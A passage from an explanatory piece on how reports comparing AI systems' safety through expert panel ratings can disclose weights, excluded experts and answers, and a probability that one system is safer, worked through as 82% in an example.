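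Readers also need to know the weights, who chose them, and the weight at which the winner changes. The organisers should list everything they excluded, such as experts who left early, answers they judged mistaken and systems they dropped, and give the result with and without each exclusion. SaferAI had a good reason for its exclusions in the Cybench pilot, but removing two of seven experts could change many rankings.

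Finally, the report should give the probability that A is safer than B and explain what it covers. Suppose redrawing the ministry's panel puts A first 90% of the time. This is roughly the chance that similar experts would prefer A. The chance that A is safer is lower, because the whole panel might be judging the wrong thing. If the organisers think there is an 80% chance that the ratings track real harm, and that otherwise either order is equally likely, the probability is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. The 80% is also a judgement, so the report should state who made it and why.
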